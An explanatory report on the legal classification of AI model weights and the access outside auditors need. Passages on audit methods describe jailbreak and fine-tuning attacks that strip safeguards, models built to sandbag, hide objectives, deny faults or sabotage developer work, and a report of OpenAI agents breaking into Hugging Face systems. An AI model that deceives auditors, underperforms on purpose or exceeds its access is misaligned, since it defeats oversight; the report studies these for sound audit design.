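# How the Legal Classification of AI Model Weights Affects Outside Audits

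## Model weights, audit access and the five legal categories

Model weights are the learned numerical parameters of an AI model, stored as files. Whoever holds the files can run the model and alter it. Regulators, safety researchers and other people outside the company that built a model, such as a novelist who suspects that it has memorized a book, sometimes want to examine the files or run tests that depend on them. Whether they can do so depends a good deal on how the law classifies the weights. The same file can count as a trade secret, as a copyrighted work or a copy of one, as personal data, as an export-controlled item, or as part of a country's critical infrastructure, and each category has its own rules about who may have access. The EU, the US and the UK set different boundaries for these categories, and some of those boundaries changed during 2026.

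### What weights are

A model uses arithmetic to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, and its weights are the numbers used in that arithmetic. During training, a program runs the model on an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wanted. The weights encode what the model has learned, according to *AI Model Weights*, an explanation from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, called parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At two bytes each, they take up about 5.6 terabytes, which is far too much for anyone to memorise but fits on one large disk.

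Source code, unlike model weights, is text that programmers write and other programmers can read. A model needs some code for training and some for running. The code in a modern language model is often unremarkable, as The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* observes, and the money has gone into the weights. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and said that someone who already had the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The weights mean almost nothing to a human reader. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likens them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, because they instruct a machine rather than a person.

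A right to see source code does not clearly include a right to see weights. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a model through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which leaves room for argument about weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission uses this power, removes most of that doubt by listing source code and model weights as separate items.

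Training data is the text, images and other material that the model learned from. The weights derive from it but do not store it the way a folder stores documents, so searching the file for a name would find nothing. The model does retain some of the material in a form from which someone can reproduce it, which lawyers and engineers call memorisation. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if a researcher can extract a passage, that is evidence that the weights encode it in some form. Much of the legal argument about copyright and personal data starts from that fact.

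Developers also guard their know-how, the methods and design tricks that make one model better than another. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that know-how, unlike weights, generally has no single digital form. It is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation can reveal some of it. An auditor who spends a day in a developer's office cannot memorize a few trillion weights, but could well remember how the model is put together. So when a developer refuses access to "the model", it helps to ask whether the refusal is meant to protect the weights, the know-how or both.

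### Why nobody can recall a copy

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and whoever has the copy can use it without the developer. They can run the model on their own or rented machines, train away its safeguards and pass it on. The developer cannot switch the copy off or see what its holder does with it.

Hosting platforms can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a real barrier to casual users. Removal does not affect copies that people have already saved or moved elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, and NTIA notes that the designers of this file-sharing system built it to escape control by any one party. NTIA adds that very large models tend to need commercial data centres, so a takedown request is more likely to work on them than on a model that runs on a laptop.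 This difference matters more as models grow.

By 2024, RAND knew of at least one, and perhaps two, accidental and irreversible leaks of models that ranked among the best of their day. The press reports it cites concern models from Meta and Mistral. Outright theft is harder to document, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

A court can order someone to delete a copy of the weights and punish them for making it, but only if it knows the copy exists. Disputes over access therefore mostly take place before anyone receives a copy, and developers and governments treat a request for the weights very differently from a request to test the model.

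### Black-box and weight-level access

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and sees only the outputs, much as an ordinary user does. Weight-level access lets the auditor inspect or compute on the model's internals. These can be the weights themselves, the activations (the intermediate numbers the model produces while processing an input) or the gradients (how much the result would change if an input or a weight changed slightly). Weight-level access also covers fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. Auditors often call all this white-box access, and they want it because it supports stronger tests than black-box access does.

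Auditors can work with a model's weights without being given a copy. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters. According to its comparison, auditors with this access can still use every technique for examining the model itself that full white-box access allows.

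| Form of access | What the auditor can do | Does the auditor hold the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and study outputs | No |
| Grey-box | The same, with some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible word | No |
| Weight-level, weights stay with the developer | Study activations, compute gradients, fine-tune | No |
| Weight-level, with a copy | All of the above, on any machine, with no further help from the developer | Yes |

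The most useful distinction for the law is probably between giving auditors a copy of the weights and letting them run tests on the developer's own servers. A developer may have a good reason to refuse the first but not the second. But Casper and colleagues warn that some test outputs, such as the weights multiplied by the activations that feed into them, may let a clever auditor reconstruct the weights. They also note that handing over a small subset of the weights is unlikely to do much harm.

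The labels are less settled than the table suggests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes fine-tuning on an auditor's own data as grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues do not. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues place both in a separate class of background information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for graded audits of AI companies, extends "white-box access" to include information about nearly everything the company does. A request for "white-box access" can therefore mean three or four different things to the people negotiating it. It is safer to name the specific operations, such as computing gradients, reading activations, fine-tuning or taking a copy.

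### Who asks for access

The people who seek access from outside fall into three groups, and the law treats them very differently.

A regulator wants to check whether a developer has complied with the law, or how serious a model's risks are. Of those seeking access, only regulators have standing powers to compel it. For general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks, the European Commission can ask for any access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, including every level of access that the developer's employees have.

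An independent evaluator is a researcher or auditing organisation outside both the developer and the state. It typically wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous, such as helping with a cyberattack, or whether it misbehaves in ways that ordinary testing misses. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) quotes a response to a US government consultation, which argued that auditors should be able to simulate the access a thief would have after stealing the model. That is a strong argument for weight-level access, but evaluators cannot compel developers to grant it. Casper and colleagues think that without legal requirements developers have strong incentives to keep access narrow.

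An affected person has a personal stake in what a model contains or does. Examples include someone whose address it repeats, an author whose novel it can recite, and a defendant whom the police identified with its help. Such people want evidence or redress, and often do not need the weights to get it. According to NTIA, inputs and outputs may be enough for a discrimination complaint. Some respondents to its consultation wanted creators and individuals to be able to request access to training datasets to find personal data or copyrighted works in them. The weights matter when the dispute is about the model itself, for instance when an author says it still contains a book and the developer denies it.

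An organisation can move from one group to another, which changes its legal position even if its staff and tests stay the same. For example, if the Commission appoints an independent evaluator as its expert, that evaluator works under the Commission's powers and confidentiality duties.

Developers have reasons to turn all of them away. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) lists the main ones: commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, a leak would waste that investment, and governments increasingly describe weight security as a matter of national security. These reasons do not by themselves excuse a developer from a legal duty. To resist a regulator or a court, a developer has to fit its reason into a category the law recognises.

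### Five categories, one file

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This easily covers weights that a developer keeps on guarded servers, but not weights that anyone can download.

Copyright, which protects original works against copying without permission, can apply to weights in two ways. The developer may claim the weights as its own work. That claim is doubtful because copyright requires human authorship and no court has settled the point, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes. Or an author may claim that the weights contain a copy of a book. The US Copyright Office leans towards the second view, though *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* criticizes the Office for citing no case in support.

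Data protection law protects the people identified by information. In the EU, it can apply to a model's weights unless the model is anonymous, meaning that nobody could obtain personal data from it by means reasonably likely to be used.

Export control protects national security, by requiring a licence before certain goods, software or knowledge go to certain countries or people.

Critical infrastructure law protects essential services such as power, water and hospitals. It applies mainly to operators and their systems, so it covers model weights only when they run inside such a system or are stored in a facility that the state protects.

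The same file can fall into all five categories at once, because each depends on a different fact about it: whether it is secret, whose expression is in it, whom it identifies, who receives it, and what relies on it. Suppose a company in California trains a model on scraped web pages, keeps the weights secret, stores one copy in Dublin and sells the model to a British water company. Trade secret law may protect the file in all three countries. EU data protection law may apply because of the people whose details the model memorised, and authors may have copyright claims. US export law may govern the transfer to Dublin, and British infrastructure rules may govern the water company's use of the model. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement resolves only the trade secret problem.

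The labels also change over time. Publishing the weights ends their trade secret status but does not help the people whose data is in them. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that added an export control for the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In May 2025 the department said it would not enforce the rule, and on 19 November 2026 it removed the entry for model weights from its control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

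US export law still applies to AI models. In June 2026, while the entry was unenforced, the department directed Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

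### Four questions for each category

Classifying the weights as a trade secret, for example, is of little use to someone seeking access until they can also answer four other questions.

1. Who may demand access? Some bodies of law give a right to a regulator, some to an individual, and some to nobody. Trade secret law is of the last kind, so a right to see the secret has to come from somewhere else, such as a regulator's statute or a court's power to order disclosure.

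2. Who may refuse? Usually the developer, but not always, and it matters whether the developer can change its mind. It can waive its own trade secret for an evaluator it trusts. It cannot waive an export licence, because that decision belongs to the government, and it cannot give up the rights of the people whose data the model holds.

3. Which act triggers the law? For trade secrets it is chiefly disclosure, for copyright copying, for personal data processing (a broad term that covers almost any use), and for export control the export. An audit can involve one of these acts without the others. Say a German engineer examines weights on the developer's own machine in California. No copy has changed hands and nothing has crossed a border. Yet the developer has disclosed a secret, and if the weights or the technology behind them are controlled, it may also have made what US law calls a deemed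 export: a release to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country.

4. What conditions follow? Access often comes with terms, such as confidentiality, security measures, a licence, or limits on what the auditor may publish. Terms can bind the developer as well. The European Commission may require a developer to turn off logging that would record what its evaluators do. Someone without official backing may have to worry about personal liability instead: NTIA lists copyright and contract claims against researchers among the main risks of outside access, and some of those it consulted wanted a legal safe harbour for research into AI risks.

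## Deciding whether an audit needs the weights

A developer asked for weight-level access will probably reply that ordinary queries are enough. A European regulator needs a good answer because its orders must meet a necessity requirement, and an independent evaluator needs one because it can only persuade the developer. The right answer depends on the test, since some tests cannot be run without the model's internals, while for others the auditor would gain more from another thousand queries.

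### Four methods and what each needs

An adversarial attack is a search for an input that makes a model fail, such as a prompt that gets it to explain something it normally refuses to. With black-box access, the auditor changes the wording, reads the reply and tries again. With gradients, the auditor can calculate which change to the input would push the model furthest towards the forbidden answer, make that change and repeat. This works directly on images because a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Text is harder because words can't be changed by small amounts, so attackers use the gradients to pick promising substitutions and then test them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues argue that human intuition and black-box searches would be very unlikely to find them.

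A black-box auditor can get some of this power by building an attack on a model whose weights are public and then trying it on the closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, early models from OpenAI and Anthropic, worked this way. But an auditor cannot alter a closed model's activations from outside. Altering them shows whether some internal state would produce the bad behaviour, even if no known prompt reaches that state. Passing this test is therefore better evidence about a model's worst case than passing a list of prompts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* cites work from 2025 in which testers with access to activations got more robust results than testers with queries alone.

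Reading activations helps when the question is what a model has registered, as opposed to what it has written. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that the auditor trains to recognise something from the activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may pander to its users' politics. With queries, an auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. If a probe cannot tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to that fact. (Or the probe is a bad one, which is the standing difficulty with this kind of evidence.)

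Fine-tuning brings out abilities that a model has but does not show. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a small number of harmful examples can undo that training, so an auditor who wants to know what a thief could do with the weights has to fine-tune the model the same way. A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well auditors can detect this. One of its teams built models that imitated weaker models unless given a password, and another team tried to identify them. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors classified one of five models correctly at first, and two of five once they could train the models.

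Those scores are poor, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. That is enough for an auditor who wants to measure a model's ability and doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging. Probes looked promising in the same study, but the auditors had trouble interpreting and validating them.

Measuring memorisation requires much less access. A language model generates text by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. An auditor who can see those probabilities needs only one pass through the model to calculate how likely it is to reproduce a passage. The auditor feeds in the opening followed by the true continuation, and multiplies together the probabilities the model gave to each correct token of the continuation. If the continuation is 50 tokens long and each correct token has a probability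 of 0.9, the chance that the model produces all of it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. An auditor with black-box access would see it about once in 200 attempts, and might well give up and conclude that the model did not contain the passage.

Researchers have used this method to measure how much of particular books a model retains. It requires the model's output probabilities but not its weights. Developers can be wary of sharing even the probabilities. *Expanding External Access* warns that evaluators could use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

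### The argument of 2024

When Casper and colleagues argued for weight-level access in 2024, the outside audits that leading developers had volunteered for were, as far as the public knew, almost entirely black-box. Their objection to black-box audits was that nobody can try every possible input, so queries can prove that a failure exists but not that none does. The auditor's choice of queries also biases the result, and a developer who knows the questions in advance can correct those answers without repairing the model. An auditor with weight-level access can run every black-box test and many others, and so should do at least as well.

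The last step needs checking, even though it looks obvious. The paper surveys techniques but does not measure how much more an auditor would find by using them, and gradient attacks, one of its main examples, work best on image models.

### The hidden-objective experiment

In 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise closer to a real audit, in which its researchers gave a model a secret objective and four teams of people looked for it. The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring ones. Reward models have biases, meaning they favour some answers for bad reasons. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the model first learned about 52 such biases from invented documents, one of them being a bias towards answers that recommend films. The researchers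 then trained it to exploit the biases and not to reveal this when questioned.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that the successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could only send queries.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the training data, which included the documents about the biases. A team could have searched that text for something odd without looking inside the model. Even the interpretability work relied on the data, because it used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features a person can try to label, and the researchers had trained that tool on the same documents. Also, only one team worked with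 queries alone, so its failure may be due to the team rather than its limited access.

A black-box method also had some success in the original experiment. When the model continued a third-person description of its own strange behaviour, 11.4% of the samples revealed something about the biases. The method failed almost completely in the open replication, which used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A sparse autoencoder used there, which had not been trained on the documents, did have a feature that became active where the model exploited a bias. But no teams tried to find the objective this time, so nobody knows whether an auditor would have understood the feature.

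### The case for black-box access

Most outsiders have only black-box access anyway. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats an external regulator who arrives after an incident as the typical black-box investigator. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that methods that need only queries become more attractive as companies grow more secretive. It also points out that external researchers and users often see real-world behaviour that never comes up in a controlled test.

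*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and that full access is often unnecessary. Queries let an auditor observe what the system does, whereas the effect of its code or training data can be disputed. The same test also works on rival models however they are built, costs little to repeat, and does not require the developer to disclose its technology.

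People usually use a model as part of a product. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists what a product adds to the model: standing instructions, filters, search tools, and rules that send different requests to different models. Changing any of these can raise or lower the risk while the weights stay the same. An auditor who studied only the weights could therefore assess the model correctly but still misjudge the product. So a regulator looking into harm to users should test the deployed system even if it also has the weights.

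Black-box audits are weak because the auditor has to trust the answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who cheats by passing off a model's response to one input as its response to another. They used small classifiers and scored their detector on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector stayed at 0.5 when it saw only the model's final prediction, however many queries it had. It gained 0.08 when it could see the raw score behind the prediction, and about another 0.11 from the hidden layers, the model's intermediate stages of calculation, but it was still far from reliable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* concedes that outputs also cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

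Outside auditors do not always get even the minimum access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. The researchers could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

### How far black-box methods have closed the gap

*AuditBench* offers the most direct comparison. It consists of 56 language models, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained not to confess it. An AI agent audited the models with different sets of tools. Using ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised that to 58%. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many fragments of text, and the target continued them outside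 the usual chat format.

No tool that read or altered activations did as well. One of them, meant to make the target more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the target produced false confessions of faults that the agent then investigated. Greater access gives an auditor more tests to choose from but also more ways to waste time, which the 2024 argument did not take into account.

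Despite these results, queries may still not be enough. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so the black-box advantage disappeared where an auditor would have needed it most. The agent was also bad at turning clues into hypotheses, and a skilled person might get more out of the same activations. The three best tools, though black-box, need more than a chat window. They require an interface that lets the auditor write the start of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or drop the chat format altogether. An access seeker who plans to rely on queries should ask for those functions by name.

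Anthropic has also tested its own behavioural audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor held test conversations with all five, and a human reviewer then sorted them correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone flagged only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured the incriminating ones. The reviewer didn't need access to the models' internals, but this was the easy case, since nobody had trained the models to hide their sabotage.

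For small models, the weights may add nothing to an audit. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit simulated networks that predict whether a patient will die. One network had learned from records that left out deaths among older women farmers. Given a tool for running calculations, Astra found the affected group in all six runs, three with the weights and three with only the network's predictions. A hospital could probably audit a simple risk score like this without asking the vendor for the weights. But the largest network in the study had 38,401 weights and 20 inputs, and a program can explore 20 inputs fairly thoroughly, which isn't possible with a model that accepts any text.

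Goyal and colleagues come closest to measuring the value of access. They varied how many of a model's layers an auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had, and measured the results. For estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups, queries and computing power mattered far more than access. That makes sense, because an auditor can estimate the gap between the two groups' average outputs from the outputs alone.

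The results for lie detection were different. The researchers trained probes on four language models of up to 72 billion parameters and scored them on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and the layer nearest the output, they averaged 0.92, and with that layer and all 3,000 transcripts, 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor could therefore ask for activations from a single layer, which a developer can record and hand over without exposing the weights. But even with full access, the probes' average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on.

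### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* starts instead with how confident the reader of an audit needs to be. In January 2026 it proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each with its own assumptions about access.

| Level | Access to the model | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, output probabilities, the model's written reasoning, safety filters on or off | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
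| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems, with all safeguards removable; some training data | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Weight-level access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | As AAL-3, with tamper-evident logs and inspection of deployment settings | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

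The proposal recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier AI (the most capable systems) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. It described AAL-3 as feasible by early 2027 at best, and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

In this scheme, the level of access rises mostly with distrust of the company. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says, while an AAL-4 auditor allows for the possibility that the company is lying. That is a sensible way to grade an audit of a whole company, but a poor way to decide how much access one narrow question requires. A novelist who wants to know whether a model can recite a book needs output probabilities, which AAL-1 already includes, and would gain little from years of monitoring.

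*Expanding External Access* instead ties its three access levels to the stakes. It suggests black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a larger jump or when the release decision depends on the result. This helps with planning, but it does not specify which test an auditor should run either.

### Matching the question to the access

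The evidence supports a rough match between common audit questions and the least access likely to answer them.

| Audit question | Least access likely to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does a deployed product treat two groups differently? | Black-box, with plenty of queries |
| Does a model have a hidden behaviour? | Black-box at first, with control over how its replies begin; then activations and training data |
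| How much of a text has a model memorised? | Output probabilities |
| Is a model lying in a particular kind of situation? | Activations from one layer, plus labelled examples of that kind of lie |
| Is the developer passing off false outputs? | Raw scores and activations, including the layer nearest the input |
| Could a determined attacker make a model misbehave? | Gradients, and the ability to alter activations |
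| What could a model do if it were hiding abilities, or if someone retrained it? | Fine-tuning |

An access seeker can use the table as follows.

1. Write the question as a claim that a test could refute. "The model is unsafe" does not justify any particular request. "The model would help to design a pathogen after fine-tuning on 100 examples" justifies a request to fine-tune it.

2. Decide whether the claim is about the product, the model inside it, or something that another person could turn the model into. Only a test of the deployed system can settle a claim about the product.

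3. Start from the least access in the table, and work out whether more queries, computing power or time could replace anything beyond it. The developer will raise this, and for a fairness audit the developer will often be right.

4. Consider what would happen to the result if the developer were cheating. If it would be worthless, ask for a way to check the answers. AAL-2, for example, has auditors compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public uses.

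5. Ask for the operation and not the file. All the tests in the table can run on the developer's servers, so a request for a copy needs a separate reason, such as evidence that the developer would interfere with them.

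## Trade secret: what a developer may withhold, and from whom

A developer that refuses access to its weights can nearly always truthfully call them a trade secret. That is a strong reason to withhold them from a competitor, but a much weaker one to withhold them from a regulator or a court. Independent evaluators have no right to access in the first place, so a developer can refuse them without claiming a trade secret.

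### Whether closed weights qualify

*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The UK copied this definition into its own regulations in 2018, before it left the EU.

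The American test, which Congress revised in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, is much the same. The statute, in govinfo's *Title 18*, covers technical information in any form, and the secret's value may be actual or potential.

Closed weights pass both tests. *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, gives weights and parameters as an example of what a company can protect as confidential information.

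A company that fine-tunes a public model on its own data has a less obvious claim to trade secret protection, since its weights derive mostly from weights anyone can download. But the EU directive also protects information that is secret in the "precise configuration and assembly" of its components, so the fine-tuned weights can still qualify. The public model does not qualify, and an auditor can study it without the company's permission.

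Auditors may find it easier to get the weights of old models. If a developer withdrew a model years ago and free ones now outperform it, the weights may have little value left as a secret. The developer could reply that the weights still reveal design choices it uses today, and in the US potential value is enough for trade secret protection.

Ordinary black-box testing rarely raises a trade secret problem. US law does not count reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, and the EU directive allows people to observe, study and test a product that is available to the public. The directive's permission does not apply if the tester has a valid legal duty not to acquire the secret. A developer's terms of use may create that duty, so even an auditor who only sends queries should read them.

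### Why an auditor can see a secret without ending it

A trade secret stays protected when its owner shows it to an outsider who must keep it confidential. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), owners lose their property right when they disclose a secret to the public or to people who have no obligation to protect its confidentiality. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement has that obligation. If every disclosure ended protection, a company would lose its secret by telling its own staff or storing it with a cloud provider.

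The European Union reaches the same result by making it unlawful to disclose a secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement or any other duty not to disclose it. A developer can therefore show a secret to an auditor bound by such a duty without losing protection, and can sue if the auditor discloses it. The duty must exist before the auditor sees anything. WIPO warns that information disclosed without an agreement generally loses its protection, so a developer's lawyers are right to stop an engineer from showing activations to a visiting researcher on the basis of an informal email.

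The duty also covers what auditors remember. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret*, a model instruction for juries in the western US, states that information an employee has memorised can be a trade secret. An auditor who later works for a rival developer can use general skill there, but not the first developer's unpublished architecture.

The remaining risk is a leak. According to the directive's preamble, the holder of a secret cannot return to its earlier position once the secret is public. A right to damages does little for the developer if the auditor is a small non-profit that may be unable to pay, which is one more reason to run the tests on the developer's own servers.

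### What secrecy does to a regulator's demand

In the EU, a developer cannot use trade secret law to refuse a valid order for access. The Trade Secrets Directive preserves every EU or national rule that requires companies to disclose secrets to public authorities so that those authorities can perform their duties. The European Commission's power to order access to general-purpose AI models is such a rule. The directive also treats disclosure required by law as lawful, and gives statutory audits as an example.

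The authority's own confidentiality duties still apply when it obtains the weights, so secrecy affects which officials see the weights, where they work on them and what they may publish. The developer can also argue that the order exceeds the authority's powers, or that the authority does not need the weights for its purpose. Both arguments concern the authority's statute, and the developer could make them even if the weights were not secret.

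American trade secret law contains a similar exception. According to govinfo's *Economic espionage*, the federal statute does not prohibit "any otherwise lawful activity" by a federal, state or local government body. Because the activity must be "otherwise lawful", an agency still needs legal authority from another source, and few American agencies have clear authority over AI models. The exception also applies only to American governments.

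### Monsanto and the takings argument

The US Constitution adds a limit with no exact European counterpart. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. One question in *Monsanto* was whether that clause protects trade secrets.

To register its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data that had cost more than $23.6 million to develop. In 1978 Congress allowed the EPA to publish much of this data and, after a period of exclusivity, to use it when judging competitors' applications. Monsanto sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets that state law treats as property. The Court then asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch of data.

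| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then provided | Was disclosure or reuse a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about disclosure of safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | A guarantee of confidentiality for trade secrets | Possibly, if compensation fell short |
| From 1 October 1978 | Notice that the EPA could disclose and reuse the data | No |

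The Court overturned the lower court's order blocking the law, because Monsanto could claim compensation from the federal government for anything it lost. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) overstates the ruling when it describes the Court as having struck down part of the law. A taking of this kind requires the government to pay the company, but it does not let the company block the law. A state that wanted the same result would have to offer its own way of claiming compensation.

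If Congress required developers to open their weights to a federal inspector before selling a model, they would know the terms in advance, as Monsanto did after 1978, and could choose whether to enter the market. A confidential inspection would also harm developers less than the EPA harmed Monsanto, because no competitor would see or use the weights. The takings argument against such a law looks weak, but it would be far stronger if the law made developers publish their weights, because publication would destroy the secret.

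The question is harder for models that already exist when such a law passes. The law's silence before 1972 did not help Monsanto, partly because pesticides had long been the subject of public concern and regulation. Large language models had no such history when developers trained the early ones. Hattingh points to a 2002 case in which a federal appeals court invalidated a Massachusetts law on publishing cigarette ingredients. Nobody had promised Philip Morris secrecy, but the court found that American legal tradition had given the company reason to expect it. How a court would treat AI may depend on whether it finds the industry more like pesticides or tobacco.

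### xAI's challenge to California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has used the takings argument against AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary has to cover twelve topics, among them the sources of the datasets and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint as calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

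On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI's takings claim failed at this stage because it was too vague. The company argued that differences between developers' datasets matter commercially, but did not allege that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret. He also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on a separate claim that the law compels speech, but that was not enough for an injunction.

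Anthropic and OpenAI, two of xAI's competitors, had already complied by publishing their summaries, according to the research institute LawAI, and this probably did not help xAI's case. xAI may have a better argument about the law's timing. Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* notes that the law also applies to systems released before it existed, so developers had no notice of the duty when they built them.

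xAI appealed. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in force. The appeal is only about whether to suspend the law for now, so the takings question will stay open whichever side wins.

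The March ruling offers access seekers limited support. xAI lost because it did not identify its secret, but a developer defending its weights could easily do so by naming the file. A better argument for access is that an audit, unlike AB 2013, need not make anything public.

### Redactions in California and New York

Two other state laws require publication but let the developer decide what to leave out. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and reports on new models. Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar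 clause because lawmakers amended the act in 2026 to align it closely with California's.

Neither law requires a developer to publish weights. The clauses matter to auditors because the published documents show what the developer claims to have tested, which an auditor needs to know to ask for the right access.

Hattingh criticised the clauses while the bills were still in draft. Almost anything inside an AI company can meet the definition of a trade secret, including its testing methods, its knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that it has achieved a particular capability. Suppose a developer invents an efficient safety test that rivals could copy once they knew the idea behind it. The developer could lawfully redact the whole test, and the public could not judge whether the test was any good. A developer could also redact something that only might be a trade secret, since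 nobody has to check whether it is one.

Under *Monsanto*, if legislatures promise now that trade secrets will always take priority over disclosure, developers may later claim a reasonable expectation of secrecy, and a stricter disclosure law could then be a taking.

Hattingh proposed barring developers from redacting, on trade secret grounds, what the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, although the law could still exempt items such as weights by name. Hattingh also proposed letting the state's attorney general challenge redactions, as the government already can for hazardous chemicals. California enacted its clause without either change.

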